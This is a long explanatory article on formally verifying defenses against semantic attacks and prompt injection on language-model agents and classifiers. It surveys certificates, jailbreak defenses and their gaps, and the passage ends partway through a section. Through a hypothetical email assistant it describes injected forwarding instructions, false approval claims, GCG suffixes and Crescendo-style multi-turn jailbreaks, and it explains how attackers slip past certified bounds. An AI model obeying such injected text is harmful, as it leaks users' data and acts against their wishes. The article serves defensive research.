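# Can Defenses Against Semantic Attacks Be Formally Verified?

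## What is a semantic attack, and what would it mean to verify a defense?

A semantic attack on a computer system works through the meaning of well-formed text, not through a malformed file or a software bug. A person or program takes an ordinary sentence at face value and acts on it, and the action causes harm. The idea dates from the 1990s, when it covered hoaxes and false data. It has become pressing since companies began to connect language models (programs that produce text by predicting what comes next) to mailboxes, files and bank accounts. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a precisely described system has a precisely stated property under listed assumptions. Such proofs exist for some defenses against semantic attacks, but they differ greatly in what they prove and how much they assume.

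Suppose Maria runs a small firm and uses an email assistant built on a language model. It reads her incoming mail, searches her mailbox, and drafts and sends replies. She has told it to send nothing about prices until she approves the draft. Two hostile emails arrive. In the first, a stranger asks about opening hours and adds, at the bottom, an instruction to forward every message about salaries to an outside address. In the second, a supplier who has asked for a higher price says that an hour ago, by phone, Maria approved the reply accepting that price. A draft of that reply is waiting, but she has not approved it.

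If the assistant forwards the salary messages, it has treated a stranger's sentence as an order from Maria. If it sends the acceptance in response to the supplier's email, it has followed Maria's own rule exactly but relied on false information.

### Where the term comes from

*The Mesh and the Net* (Libicki, 1994), an essay on the future of warfare, sorts attacks on computer networks into physical, syntactic and semantic ones. A physical attack destroys wires and electronics. A syntactic attack, such as a virus, disables the network's operating logic. A semantic attack inserts false statements into the network and passes them off as real. Libicki wrote that semantic attacks might be the most dangerous in practice and physical attacks the least, the reverse of how a casual observer would rank them.

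In several of his examples, the victim is a machine. In one, an automated loan officer receives many applications, all fake, asking for loans to be paid into accounts at a bank missing from its register. It concludes that it must relax its rules to win the business, and so gives credibility to a front for arms traffickers. A year later, Libicki (1995), in *What Is Information Warfare?*, added a way to distinguish semantic attacks from hacking. A hacked system fails and stops, whereas a system under semantic attack keeps running and appears to work correctly, but produces answers "at variance with reality". Maria's assistant would fit that description, since its log would show one acceptance sent and no errors.

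The security writer Bruce Schneier took up the three-way division six years after Libicki's first essay. Schneier (2000), in *The Third Wave of Network Attacks*, began with a hoax from that August. Internet Wire, a service that distributes press releases, received a forged email stating that Emulex's chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. Internet Wire posted the news without checking it, other outlets repeated it, and Emulex's share price fell 61 percent, from $113 to $43, before anyone exposed the fraud. Schneier ran the essay in his newsletter of 15 October 2000 and credited the division to Libicki. Three years later, Schneier (2003), in *Are you sophisticated enough to recognize an Internet scam?*, applied the term "semantic attack" to fake PayPal emails and wrote that he had named such attacks himself, although the phrase already appears in Libicki's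 1994 text.

Schneier defined semantic attacks as attacks on the way humans assign meaning to content. But he also expected them to be worse against computers, because a program accepts a narrow input and cannot check other sources as a person can. He noted that the investors who lost the most in the Emulex hoax had preprogrammed their sell orders.

Libicki thought that digital signatures and human oversight would probably be in place by the time anyone built systems worth attacking, but Schneier dismissed signatures and authentication as "magic wands" and argued that any solution would have to address "the people problem, not the math problem". Schneier was right about signatures in Maria's case, since a signature would only prove that her supplier wrote the email, which is true even though the email's content is false. It is less clear that he was right to dismiss the mathematics, because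 the reader under attack is now often software, like Maria's assistant, which she can have redesigned.

### Why databases have a fix that language models lack

The obvious precedent for such a redesign is SQL injection, an attack on programs that query databases in the language SQL. Suppose a website looks up a customer's balance by pasting whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks. A visitor who types `tom` produces a harmless query. A visitor who types `tom' or '1'='1` produces this one:

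```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data
WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after `tom` ends the name early, and the database parses the rest as part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', the condition holds for every row, and the visitor gets every customer's balance.

The remedy is a parameterized query. The developer first gives the database a complete command with a slot in it:

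```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data
WHERE user_name = ?
```

The visitor's text goes into the slot separately, as a value. The database never parses it as SQL, so no choice of characters can turn it into a command. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers, explains that with the same hostile input, the database looks for a customer whose name is the whole string `tom' or '1'='1` and finds nobody.

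A language model has no such slot. The software around it joins Maria's instructions, the stranger's email and everything else into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model computes a likely next token from the whole sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK National Cyber Security Centre, David C wrote that the model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark the email as data, and they can train a model to give marked text less authority. David C described both as attempts to add a distinction that the technology doesn't make itself. He concluded that developers may never stop these attacks as completely as they can stop SQL injection.

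He preferred the comparison to a confused deputy, an old name for a high-privilege program that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argued that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should use ordinary deterministic software to limit what it can do. His argument concerns only the model, so it leaves open whether a boundary in the surrounding software could serve the same purpose as the slot. Designs that isolate untrusted text are based on that idea.

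A parameterized SQL query keeps data from becoming code, but it doesn't stop the data from being wrong. OWASP warns that an attacker can replace one legal value with another, such as someone else's account, and access records without injecting anything. The supplier's email is an attack of this kind. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would read "Maria approved this" as data and still have to decide whether to rely on it.

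### Agents and prompt injection

A language model alone only produces text. An *agent* is a language model connected to software that carries out its *tool calls*, which are requests to use outside software, for example to send an email or fetch a page. Maria's assistant is an agent. When the model writes a request to send a message, with an address and a body, the surrounding software contacts the mail server and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Any text that a tool returns, including a sentence in an email, can therefore influence the next tool call.

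*Prompt injection* is text that a language model treats as an instruction or an authorization against the user's intent. Some researchers call it direct when the user types the hostile text and indirect when it arrives in material from a third party, such as an email, a web page or a job applicant's CV. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) uses the same term for both. Only the indirect kind matters for an assistant with an honest user, and both of Maria's hostile emails are examples of it. A *jailbreak* is text, usually from the user, that gets a model to break rules its developer trained into it, such as a rule against explaining how to make a weapon. It needs no third party and no tools.

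Researchers usually test defenses by experiment. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, measures how often agents finish ordinary tasks and how often they follow injected instructions. It hides these instructions in simulated mailboxes, bank accounts, travel bookings and team chats. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that fixed programs then check the simulated environment for effects such as whether money moved or an email went out.

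A good test score is evidence only about the attacks included in the test, and an attacker can write others. For that reason, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues classify better prompts, special training and detection programs as heuristics, which make attacks harder but guarantee nothing. A guarantee has to cover every text an attacker could write.

### The four parts of a guarantee

Any formal guarantee has four parts:

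- a model of the system, meaning a mathematical description of what it does;
- a property that the system should always have;
- an attacker model, which fixes what the attacker can see and change;
- a proof that no attacker of that kind can make the modeled system violate the property.

SQL injection is a complete worked example. In *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), Su and Wassermann gave what they described as the first formal definition of the attack. They modeled a web application as a function that takes the user's inputs, may clean them up, and joins them with the programmer's fixed strings to make a query. Their property concerns the query's parse tree, the diagram of how a database breaks a command into parts. Each piece of user input must fill exactly one node of the tree, such as one name or one number. The input `tom` fills one node, but `tom'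 or '1'='1` spans several, so the definition counts it as an attack. The model assumes that the programmer's strings are correct and that the attacker can only choose the inputs, not take over the web server by another route.

Su and Wassermann then built a checker, SQLCHECK, that puts invisible brackets around every input. It parses the finished query with a grammar that allows those brackets only around permitted units. They proved that it catches every attack that fits the definition and raises no false alarms. On real web applications, it made no errors and took about three milliseconds per query.

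Six years later, Ray and Ligatti showed in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* that the definition missed some attacks and flagged some harmless inputs. If a form asks for a PIN and the attacker types `exit()`, the input is one complete function call. It fills a single node, so SQLCHECK can let it through, and the attacker may shut down the database. SQLCHECK can also block a query that contains no injected code. For example, a user may type a file name and a file extension in two boxes, which the application joins with a dot. Neither input fills a node by itself, so SQLCHECK blocks the query. The operator of SQLCHECK can forbid function calls, but Ray and Ligatti doubted that an engineer would know in advance which units to forbid. They did not dispute the 2006 proof, but the property it concerned is slightly different from what a database owner wants.

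Even for SQL, a small language with a written grammar, the definition of an attack had to be corrected. In English, an order parses the same way whether it comes from Maria or a stranger.

### What can be stated about Maria's assistant

Suppose Maria asks for a proof that her assistant is never fooled. Somebody would first have to specify, for every possible email, which responses count as being fooled. The email's wording isn't enough to decide this. "Please forward the salary messages to Jonas" is a routine request if Maria's accountant sends it and she expects it, but an attack if a stranger sends it. "Maria approved the reply" is true on some days and false on others. Whether the assistant was fooled depends on what Maria wants and on what happened on the telephone, and neither is in the email or the assistant's records. A proof can only cover what its model of the system contains, so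 "never fooled" is not yet a claim that anyone could prove. Filters that try to judge meaning face this problem and are also subject to some impossibility results.

Now take a more modest request: no email goes to an address outside this list. Call the list *L*. The property reads:

> For all incoming text and all outputs of the language model, if an email leaves for address *r*, then *r* is in *L*.

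Every term in it has a definite meaning. To make it true, Maria's developer puts a short piece of conventional software between the model and the mail server. The software checks the recipient of each requested email and blocks the email if the recipient is not in *L*.

The safest attacker model is the worst case. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on the paper of the same name, recommends treating anyone who can insert text into the model's input as having complete control of what the model does next, including its tool calls. The proof is then short. Suppose an email went out to address *r*. All outgoing email goes through the checking software, which passes a message on only after finding its recipient in *L*, so *r* is in *L*. This proof doesn't depend on what the stranger wrote or how the language model works, so it holds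 even if the model is easily fooled.

The guarantee depends on the assumptions. The checking software must be the only route to the mail server, and the attacker must have no way to edit *L*. The addresses the software checks must be the ones the mail server uses, including those for copies and blind copies. The property also covers only email. If the assistant can fetch web pages too, the stranger can ask it to request a page whose web address contains the salary figures. The request then delivers the figures to the stranger's web server, even though the theorem is still true.

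The theorem also doesn't restrict what an email contains. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits in advance to reading today's calendar and sending the schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar cannot change the recipient, but it can change the body of the message. The restriction is also inconvenient, since Maria's assistant can no longer answer a new customer until she adds the address to *L*.

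If the list is in place and the assistant has no other way to send data out, the salary messages cannot go to the stranger's address. The acceptance can still go out, because the supplier is a regular correspondent whose address is on the list. To stop it, Maria needs another property, for instance that no reply about prices leaves before she has pressed an approval button that the language model cannot press. Approval is then an event that trusted software records, rather than a claim in somebody's email, so a proof can refer to it. Maria also has to look at the draft before she presses the button.

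## What does a robustness certificate for text prove?

The proof about Maria's address list assumes that the language model might output anything. Other research tries to prove something about the model itself. That model is usually a classifier, which reads a text and gives it one of a few labels, such as "harmless" or "suspicious". A *robustness certificate* is a proof that a model's output on one input, here the label for one text, stays the same under every change in a defined set. The set of changes is the attacker model, and the unchanged label is the property being proved.

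A certificate is specific to one input text, so a classifier can have certificates for some texts but not others. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

The research began because very small changes to a text can flip its label. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a film review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". An ordinary classifier labeled the review negative, but changing "found" to "discovered" flipped the label to positive. Testing every combination of such swaps is infeasible because the median review in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, has 10^31 variants if an attacker may replace each word with a similar one.

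### Bounding every synonym at once

Two teams published the first certificates for neural text classifiers in 2019, and both used *interval bound propagation*. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers and passes them through layers of arithmetic. Interval bound propagation replaces each number with a range from its lowest to its highest value among the word and its permitted synonyms. It then computes the lowest and highest values each layer could output. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no combination of permitted synonyms can change the predicted label.

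Jia and colleagues used this method to reach a certified accuracy of 74.2 percent on 1,000 IMDB reviews. They had to train the network to keep the ranges narrow, since an ordinarily trained one reached 0.1 percent. This training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89 to 81 percent.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) covers typing errors as well as synonyms. Even the short sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 variants with up to three slips onto a neighboring key. The paper's specification excludes paraphrases.

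The ranges widen with every layer, which limits the method to small networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges became too wide to certify anything for BERT, a much deeper language model that Google released in 2018.

### Certification by vote

*Randomized smoothing* doesn't need access to the network's internals. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a text, has the classifier label each one, and takes the majority label. A small change to the text affects only some of the copies, which limits how much it can change the vote. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes a version for images that hides most of the pixels, and later researchers applied the same idea to text by hiding words.

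Suppose a classifier labels a 100-word email as harmless or suspicious by voting repeatedly. For each vote, it sees 10 words chosen at random, with the other 90 blanked out. The attacker may replace any *r* words in the email with any others.

Now compare the votes on the original and the altered email, using the same random choices for both. If the ten visible words include none of the replaced ones, the classifier receives exactly the same input both times and gives the same label. A vote can change only if at least one replaced word is visible. The share of choices for which that happens is

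> Δ(r) = 1 − C(100−r, 10) / C(100, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For three replaced words, the fraction works out as

> C(97, 10) / C(100, 10) = (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.73

so at most 27 percent of the votes can change. With two labels the winner needs more than half the votes. If "suspicious" has a share above about 0.50 + 0.27 = 0.77 on the original email, it still wins after any three replacements.

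| Replaced words | Largest shift in vote share | Share needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.53 | none is enough |

The certificate can cover at most six words, however good the classifier is, because for seven words even a unanimous vote could drop to 0.47, which is less than a majority. With more than two labels, the winner's lead over the runner-up must exceed twice the shift, because every vote the winner loses might go to the runner-up.

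The argument works for any classifier, but it requires the true vote share. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words from 100, so the defender samples perhaps a thousand and calculates how low the true share could plausibly be. If 800 of 1,000 sampled votes are for "suspicious", the true share is above roughly 0.778 with 95 percent confidence, just over the 0.773 needed for three words. A certificate based on sampling can therefore be wrong by chance, but the defender can make that as unlikely as they want by taking more votes.

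Hiding more words lets a certificate cover more replacements. If each vote is based on five words instead of ten, the certificate can cover up to 12 replacements, but the classifier must then judge an email from five words. *MaskPure* (2024) reports results for RanMASK, which hides words in this way, on AG News, a collection of short news items sorted into four topics. When the share of hidden words rose from 40 to 90 percent, the median certificate went from covering one replaced word to covering five, and accuracy fell from 96.2 to 91.1 percent.

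### Synonyms, insertions and reordering

A defender can certify many more changes if the attacker must choose replacements from a list of synonyms than if the attacker may put any word anywhere. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) describes a voting method for the synonym case. Before each vote, it replaces every word with a random pick from that word's list of up to 100 related words. If an attacker swaps "good" for "great", the votes draw from the list for "great" instead, but the two lists mostly contain the same words. If they share 95 of 100 entries, the swap can change at most 5 percent of the votes. For several swaps the overlaps multiply, so three of them can change at most 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. The bound passes 50 percent at 14 such swaps, compared with seven in the example above.

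Ye and colleagues allowed the attacker to swap every word in the text at once. With BERT, they reached a certified accuracy of 87.35 percent on IMDB. An existing attack cut the accuracy of an unprotected BERT from 91 to 20.1 percent. With a smaller network, their certified accuracy was 81.16 percent on IMDB, slightly above the 79.74 percent they measured for Jia's method, but only 24.92 percent on Amazon reviews. They also proved that their bound is the best possible given only the vote shares of the top two labels.

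The certificates described so far cover only word replacement, so an attacker can void one by inserting a single word. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended smoothing to inserted, deleted and reordered words. It represented a text as a list of word vectors (the numbers that stand for each word) plus a record of each word's position, and disturbed both at random. For reordering it shuffled positions, for deletion it blanked out vectors, and for insertion it shuffled positions and added random noise to the vectors. The table shows its best certified accuracy with BERT for each type of change.

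| Data set | Ordinary accuracy | Synonyms | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon | 94.4% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| IMDB | 91.5% | 89.6% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

These percentages set no minimum size for the change, though they seem to show almost no downside. What a certificate covers depends on how Zhang and colleagues measure a change. For reordering, they add up how many places each word has moved. In a text of *n* words, their insertion and deletion certificates can cover that total only up to *n*.

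*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) works out what this means in whole words. If a text fills all 100 places in a classifier's input, deleting the first word moves each of the other 99 words up one place and moves the gap 99 places to the end. The total is 198, almost twice the limit. Insertions have the same problem. So for any text longer than two words, the Text-CRS certificates do not guarantee that the label stays the same after one insertion or deletion at an arbitrary place.

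Huang and colleagues' own method counts whole words. For each vote, it deletes most of the words at random, typically 90 percent. This usually removes a word that the attacker has inserted, leaving a copy that the original text could also have produced. The certificate covers any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements up to a total of *r*, a count known as *edit distance*. The median *r* was two for AG News and IMDB, six for spam detection, and eight for a collection of news articles averaging 385 words. A year later, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deleted a larger share of the words in longer texts and raised the mean *r* by more than 50 percent.

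### Certifying a commercial language model

Voting requires only the classifier's answers, so it also works with models that a company offers only online. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied it to GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. They first used a language model to cut each text down to its most important words. They then made 1,000 copies, replacing randomly chosen words with synonyms, grouped copies with similar meanings, and counted votes only in the largest group.

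Their certificates covered an average of 1.58 replaced words for SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), 3.51 for AG News and 1.16 for GSM8K (school math problems). RanMASK's certificates covered 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on the same shortened texts.

The theorem behind these numbers adds one factor to the formula in the worked example. Wang and colleagues multiply the shift Δ by γ, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how often a vote changes when a replaced word is visible. With γ = 1, the formula is unchanged and holds for every classifier. In their experiments, however, they set γ to the winning label's vote share, on the assumption that whether a replaced word is visible is roughly independent of how the classifier votes on the original text. *MaskPure* uses the same estimate.

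An attacker has an incentive to break that assumption by replacing the words on which the verdict depends. In the worked example, a vote share of 0.75 is too low to certify three words, because 0.75 − 0.27 = 0.48. With γ = 0.75, the shift shrinks from 0.27 to 0.21, the result becomes 0.54, and the text counts as certified. The estimate matters little when the vote is nearly unanimous, but in closer votes part of the reported radius may not be guaranteed.

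The certificate also counts changes to the shortened text. An attacker who edits the full text can change which words survive the shortening, and the proof does not cover this. The proof requires that whatever fills a hidden position depends only on the visible words, so that the attacker's word has no influence while it is hidden. Filling the position with a synonym violates this requirement because the synonym depends on the hidden word.

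### Why the proof does not cover meaning

Suppose someone repaired all these gaps, and Maria's classifier had a sound three-word certificate for the stranger's email, which asks her assistant to "forward every message about salaries". The stranger could write "send me whatever mentions pay" instead. This means nearly the same thing but shares no words with the original, so it takes five replacements, more than the certificate covers. A paraphrase of the whole email could change all 100 words. But "do not forward every message about salaries" is only two insertions away from the original and asks for the opposite. Adding just "not" to "please do forward it" also reverses the request.

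The certified set consists of texts within a few edits of the original, but the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this in *AdaptDel*, calling edit distance "a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. The size of the set can hide this problem. Eight edits to one of those 385-word news articles can produce more than 10^54 different texts, but none of them is a thorough paraphrase of the article.

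Synonym lists capture meaning better, but still only approximately. Jia and colleagues tried treating all words linked by a chain of listed neighbors as equivalent. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 fell into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Each link in such a chain may look reasonable even though the words at its two ends are opposites. Similarly, the 2022 paper on causal intervention found that the lists SAFER uses for its votes connect many unrelated words, which reduces the classifier's accuracy.

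Even a single word swap can leave room for debate about whether the meaning has changed. In the opening example of *CluCERT*, someone praises an airline's response to delayed flights as "thoughtful", and an attacker changes the word to "polite". Wang and colleagues present the resulting change of label as an error, but a human reader might well think "polite" is fainter praise.

For some texts, the correct answer changes within the certified set, so the certificate guarantees a mistake. Suppose a school math problem says that a girl buys five apples at two dollars each. If an attacker changes "five" to "six", the correct answer goes from ten dollars to twelve. A certificate for one replaced word covers every replacement, including that one, so it proves that the model will still answer ten. A larger certified radius is therefore not obviously an improvement for math problems.

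No useful classifier can be certified on every text. Any 100-word email can be turned into any other 100-word email through at most 100 single-word replacements. If the classifier labels the first email harmless and the last suspicious, at least one of those replacements must change the label. The emails just before and after it cannot have even a one-word certificate. A classifier with a certificate for every text would therefore have to give the same label to all texts of the same length.

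A certificate also fits Maria's situation poorly for a more basic reason. It compares a text with altered versions of it, but the stranger can write a new email instead of altering one that the classifier has already caught. If the classifier wrongly labels the new email harmless by a wide margin, the vote will still produce a valid certificate that it stays "harmless" under any three replacements, because the certificate proves only that the label is stable. Jia and colleagues called this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient for a model that truly understands language.

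### What the certificates are still good for

A sound certificate still holds for every change it covers. Typing errors, synonyms from a fixed list and short insertions are real methods of attack, and the guarantee holds even against an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defense. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues describe an automated attack that got a spam message past an unprotected classifier by inserting two words. Their certificate for the same message covered any three edits, so it ruled out that attack and all others within that limit, including ones not yet invented.

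Such a guarantee is most useful when something forces the attacker to leave a text largely as it is. For example, a seller may want a page to rank higher in search results but still be readable to customers. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to search ranking, using the same reasoning as in the 100-word email. If the attacker has altered only a few words, most of the masked copies will not contain all of them. The guarantee is also useful against typing errors, since a misspelled word usually keeps its meaning and the correct label does not change.

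Researchers have built certificates of this kind for chat models too, with similar limits on the number of edits. But Maria's correspondents can write whatever they like. Even an attacker who could only add to an existing email could exceed the limit, because a false claim that she has approved something takes about ten words, and the best possible certificate in the worked example covers at most six.

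## Can a language model itself be proved to resist hostile text?

The certificates so far cover classifiers that choose among a few labels. Maria's assistant runs on a language model that writes free text, and she wants a proof that no email can make it write the wrong thing. Researchers have tried to prove something similar for chat models, mostly against jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are easier to handle because a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whoever sends it, whereas a request to forward salary messages may be legitimate, depending on the sender.

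### Erasing tokens until the harmful request is left

An automated attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The string usually looks like gibberish. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) that adding 20 such tokens to the end of a prompt could cut GPT-3.5's refusal rate for harmful requests to 16 percent.

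Their defense, *erase-and-check*, undoes the addition by brute force. It needs a filter that labels a prompt harmful or safe, and a number *d*, the most tokens the attacker may add. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to *d*. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, erase-and-check rejects the prompt. The proof that this works takes three lines:

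Suppose the filter labels the bare request P harmful, and the attacker sends P + α, where α has at most *d* tokens. Erasing α leaves P, so P is one of the versions that erase-and-check tests. The filter labels P harmful, so erase-and-check rejects P + α.

The argument doesn't depend on what α contains, so it holds for gibberish and fluent English alike. It also makes certified accuracy easy to measure. Kumar and colleagues counted how many harmful prompts the filter caught with no tokens added, and didn't need to run any attacks. Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, caught 92 percent of 520 prompts when used as the filter. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the job, caught all 120 of the prompts it was tested on. When they allowed for 20 added tokens at the end, the Llama 2 version wrongly rejected about 3 percent of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version about 2 percent.

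The cost depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. These are the numbers of versions to check when a prompt arrives with 100 tokens:

| What the attacker may have added | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 tokens, each anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 6 tokens, each anywhere | about 1.27 billion |

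The third figure is the total of the original prompt, 100 versions with one token erased, 4,950 with two erased and 161,700 with three erased. In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, the average time per prompt rose from 0.3 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six.

Every extra version also gives the filter another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. The experiments with Llama 2 stopped at blocks of 12 tokens because accuracy and speed had deteriorated too much. Better filters would help, but some false alarms follow from the theorem itself. "How do I steal a car" is a harmful request, and adding "in Grand Theft Auto" turns it into a question about a video game. If the filter catches the shorter prompt, erase-and-check is guaranteed to reject the longer one too.

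The theorem's main assumption is that the harmful request, P, appears word for word somewhere in the prompt. If an attacker rephrases the request, the new wording is a new P, and the theorem helps only if the filter catches that wording too. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to P itself for future work. In Maria's case, the filter would have to label "forward every message about salaries" harmful on its own, so it would also block the same request from Maria.

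The theorem also applies only to the filter and the loop around it, so the chat model behind them can be as vulnerable to hostile text as before.

### Voting on whether to refuse

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, include the chat model itself in their proof. Their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, adapts the voting scheme from the 100-word email example. In each vote, the model sees all the developer's fixed text but only a random share of the user's tokens, and it either refuses or complies. Ordinary chat models perform poorly on prompts with many missing tokens, so they first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on such prompts.

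With 70 percent of the user's tokens visible in each vote, the success rate of GCG fell from 84.2 to 1.2 percent. The success rates of two other automated attacks, TAP and AutoDAN, fell from around 70 percent to below 2 percent. These results apply only to the attacks tested. Cheng and colleagues also report certificates covering a median of eight changed tokens at this setting, but their proof does not support them.

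With 70 percent of the tokens visible in each vote, one changed token appears in 70 percent of the votes and might flip all of those votes. Even a unanimous vote to refuse could then drop to 30 percent, so the method cannot certify resistance to a single changed token.

The error is in the last step of the derivation. Let ρ be the share of votes in which no changed token is visible, here 0.3. The proof correctly derives that the winner's lead must exceed 2 − 2ρ, or 1.4, which no vote can satisfy because the largest possible lead is 1. But the theorem as printed requires a lead of only more than 1 − 2ρ, or 0.4. The paper contains a counterexample, a model with a hidden trigger that complies whenever one particular token is visible. The printed theorem certifies this model because it refuses every time without the trigger, which gives it a lead of 1, but it complies in 70 percent of the votes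 when the trigger is added.

The next table compares the reported certificates with the maximum the proof allows, assuming a unanimous vote on a long prompt. The last column gives the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Tokens visible per vote | Reported median certificate | Most the proof allows | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens | 34.2% |
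| 20% | 24 tokens | 3 tokens | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 tokens | 1 token | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 tokens | none | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 tokens | none | 67.9% |

Nothing is certified at the settings where the model is still useful. The drop in attack success may still be real, since training on prompts with gaps could well make a model harder to fool. But it's the same kind of evidence as any other benchmark score, and a 20-token GCG suffix would be longer than even the best valid certificate in the table covers.

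### From one message to a conversation

Many jailbreaks take several turns. In a Crescendo-style attack, a user might start with home improvement, move on to how locks work, and then ask for a tutorial on picking them. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to put a lower bound on the probability that a model stays safe through *k* turns of attack.

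The simplest lower bound on the chance of staying safe throughout a conversation is sound, but it shrinks quickly. Let *p* be the lowest probability that the next turn is safe, across all safe points in a conversation and all messages the attacker may send there. Then the chance of staying safe for *k* turns is at least *pᵏ*. With *p* = 0.95, this bound is about 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty.

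To get a better bound, Liu and colleagues need an assumption about how one turn affects the next. One candidate is *safety persistence*. They represent each conversation as a point in a mathematical space and call its distance from the unsafe region the safety margin. The model has persistence β if, from every safe point and for every permitted message, there is a probability of at least β that the next point is both safe and keeps a fixed fraction of the margin. The bound for *k* turns is then β^k, which they present as an improvement whenever β is larger than *p*.

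The probability of being safe and keeping the margin cannot exceed the probability of being safe, so under these definitions β is at most *p*, and β^k is at most p^k. The reported estimates for Llama 2 are 0.79 for β and 0.78 for *p*, which cannot both be exact.

Their other assumption concerns the subject of the conversation. They divide the space into regions and estimate one probability for staying safe within a region and another for staying safe while moving between regions. In their worked example, a turn within a region is safe with probability 0.98 and a move with probability 0.7. Twenty turns with three moves give

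> 0.98^17 × 0.7^3 ≈ 0.24

compared with 0.12 from the simple bound with *p* = 0.9. But the attacker has a say in how often the conversation moves. If nothing stopped the attacker from forcing a move at every turn, the result would be 0.7^20, or 0.0008. The theorem does take the worst route that the map of regions permits, so it escapes this objection only if the map is right. Liu and colleagues drew the map by clustering 500 harmless conversations, and they acknowledge that it may not cover the places an attacker would go.

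The reported numbers are also weak because the theorem requires the result for the worst message the attacker could send, but the experiments used the average result of 100 random edits per region. If one permitted edit in a thousand breaks the model, 100 random edits will miss it about nine times out of ten.

Even taken at face value, the bounds are modest. The best was for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which was certified to stay safe through five turns with a probability of at least 0.55, and through ten with at least 0.32. The bounds cover an attacker who changes at most five characters per message, and Liu and colleagues state that no formal guarantee extends to Crescendo. In their tests of scripted attacks of that type, GPT-4o stayed safe through five turns in 78 percent of trials and through ten in 62 percent. A program judged whether answers were safe by checking for refusal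 phrases and forbidden keywords. Liu and colleagues note that the measured rates were always above the certified ones, but this is weak support for the bounds, because a mild enough attack would leave the measured rate above almost any bound.

### Blocking attention inside the network

Another way to get a guarantee is to change the network so that hostile text cannot reach certain parts of the computation. Language models move information between tokens through *attention*. At each layer, the model updates its internal state for each token using a weighted average of information from other tokens. A token whose weight is exactly zero contributes nothing to that average.

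Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, uses this in a design called Contextual Integrity Verification. It gives every token one of five trust levels, which from highest to lowest are the developer's system prompt, the user, tools, documents and the web. A cryptographic signature on each token stops an attacker from changing its level. The modified network then sets the attention weight to zero wherever a more trusted token would draw on a less trusted one.

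Gupta's theorem is a form of noninterference, the property that changing one class of inputs changes nothing that a given observer sees. It covers the network's internal states:

> If token *p* has lower trust than token *q*, the final internal state at *q* does not depend on the input at *p*.

The proof goes layer by layer. Within a layer, only attention moves information between tokens, and the direct route from *p* to *q* has weight zero. Information can't reach *q* indirectly through other tokens either, because each step can only pass it to a token of equal or lower trust, and *q* is more trusted than *p*.

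However, the mask printed in the paper is reversed. Its formula stops less trusted tokens from attending to more trusted ones but lets more trusted tokens attend to less trusted ones, which must be blocked for the theorem to hold. The proof applies to the corrected mask, so the discussion below assumes it.

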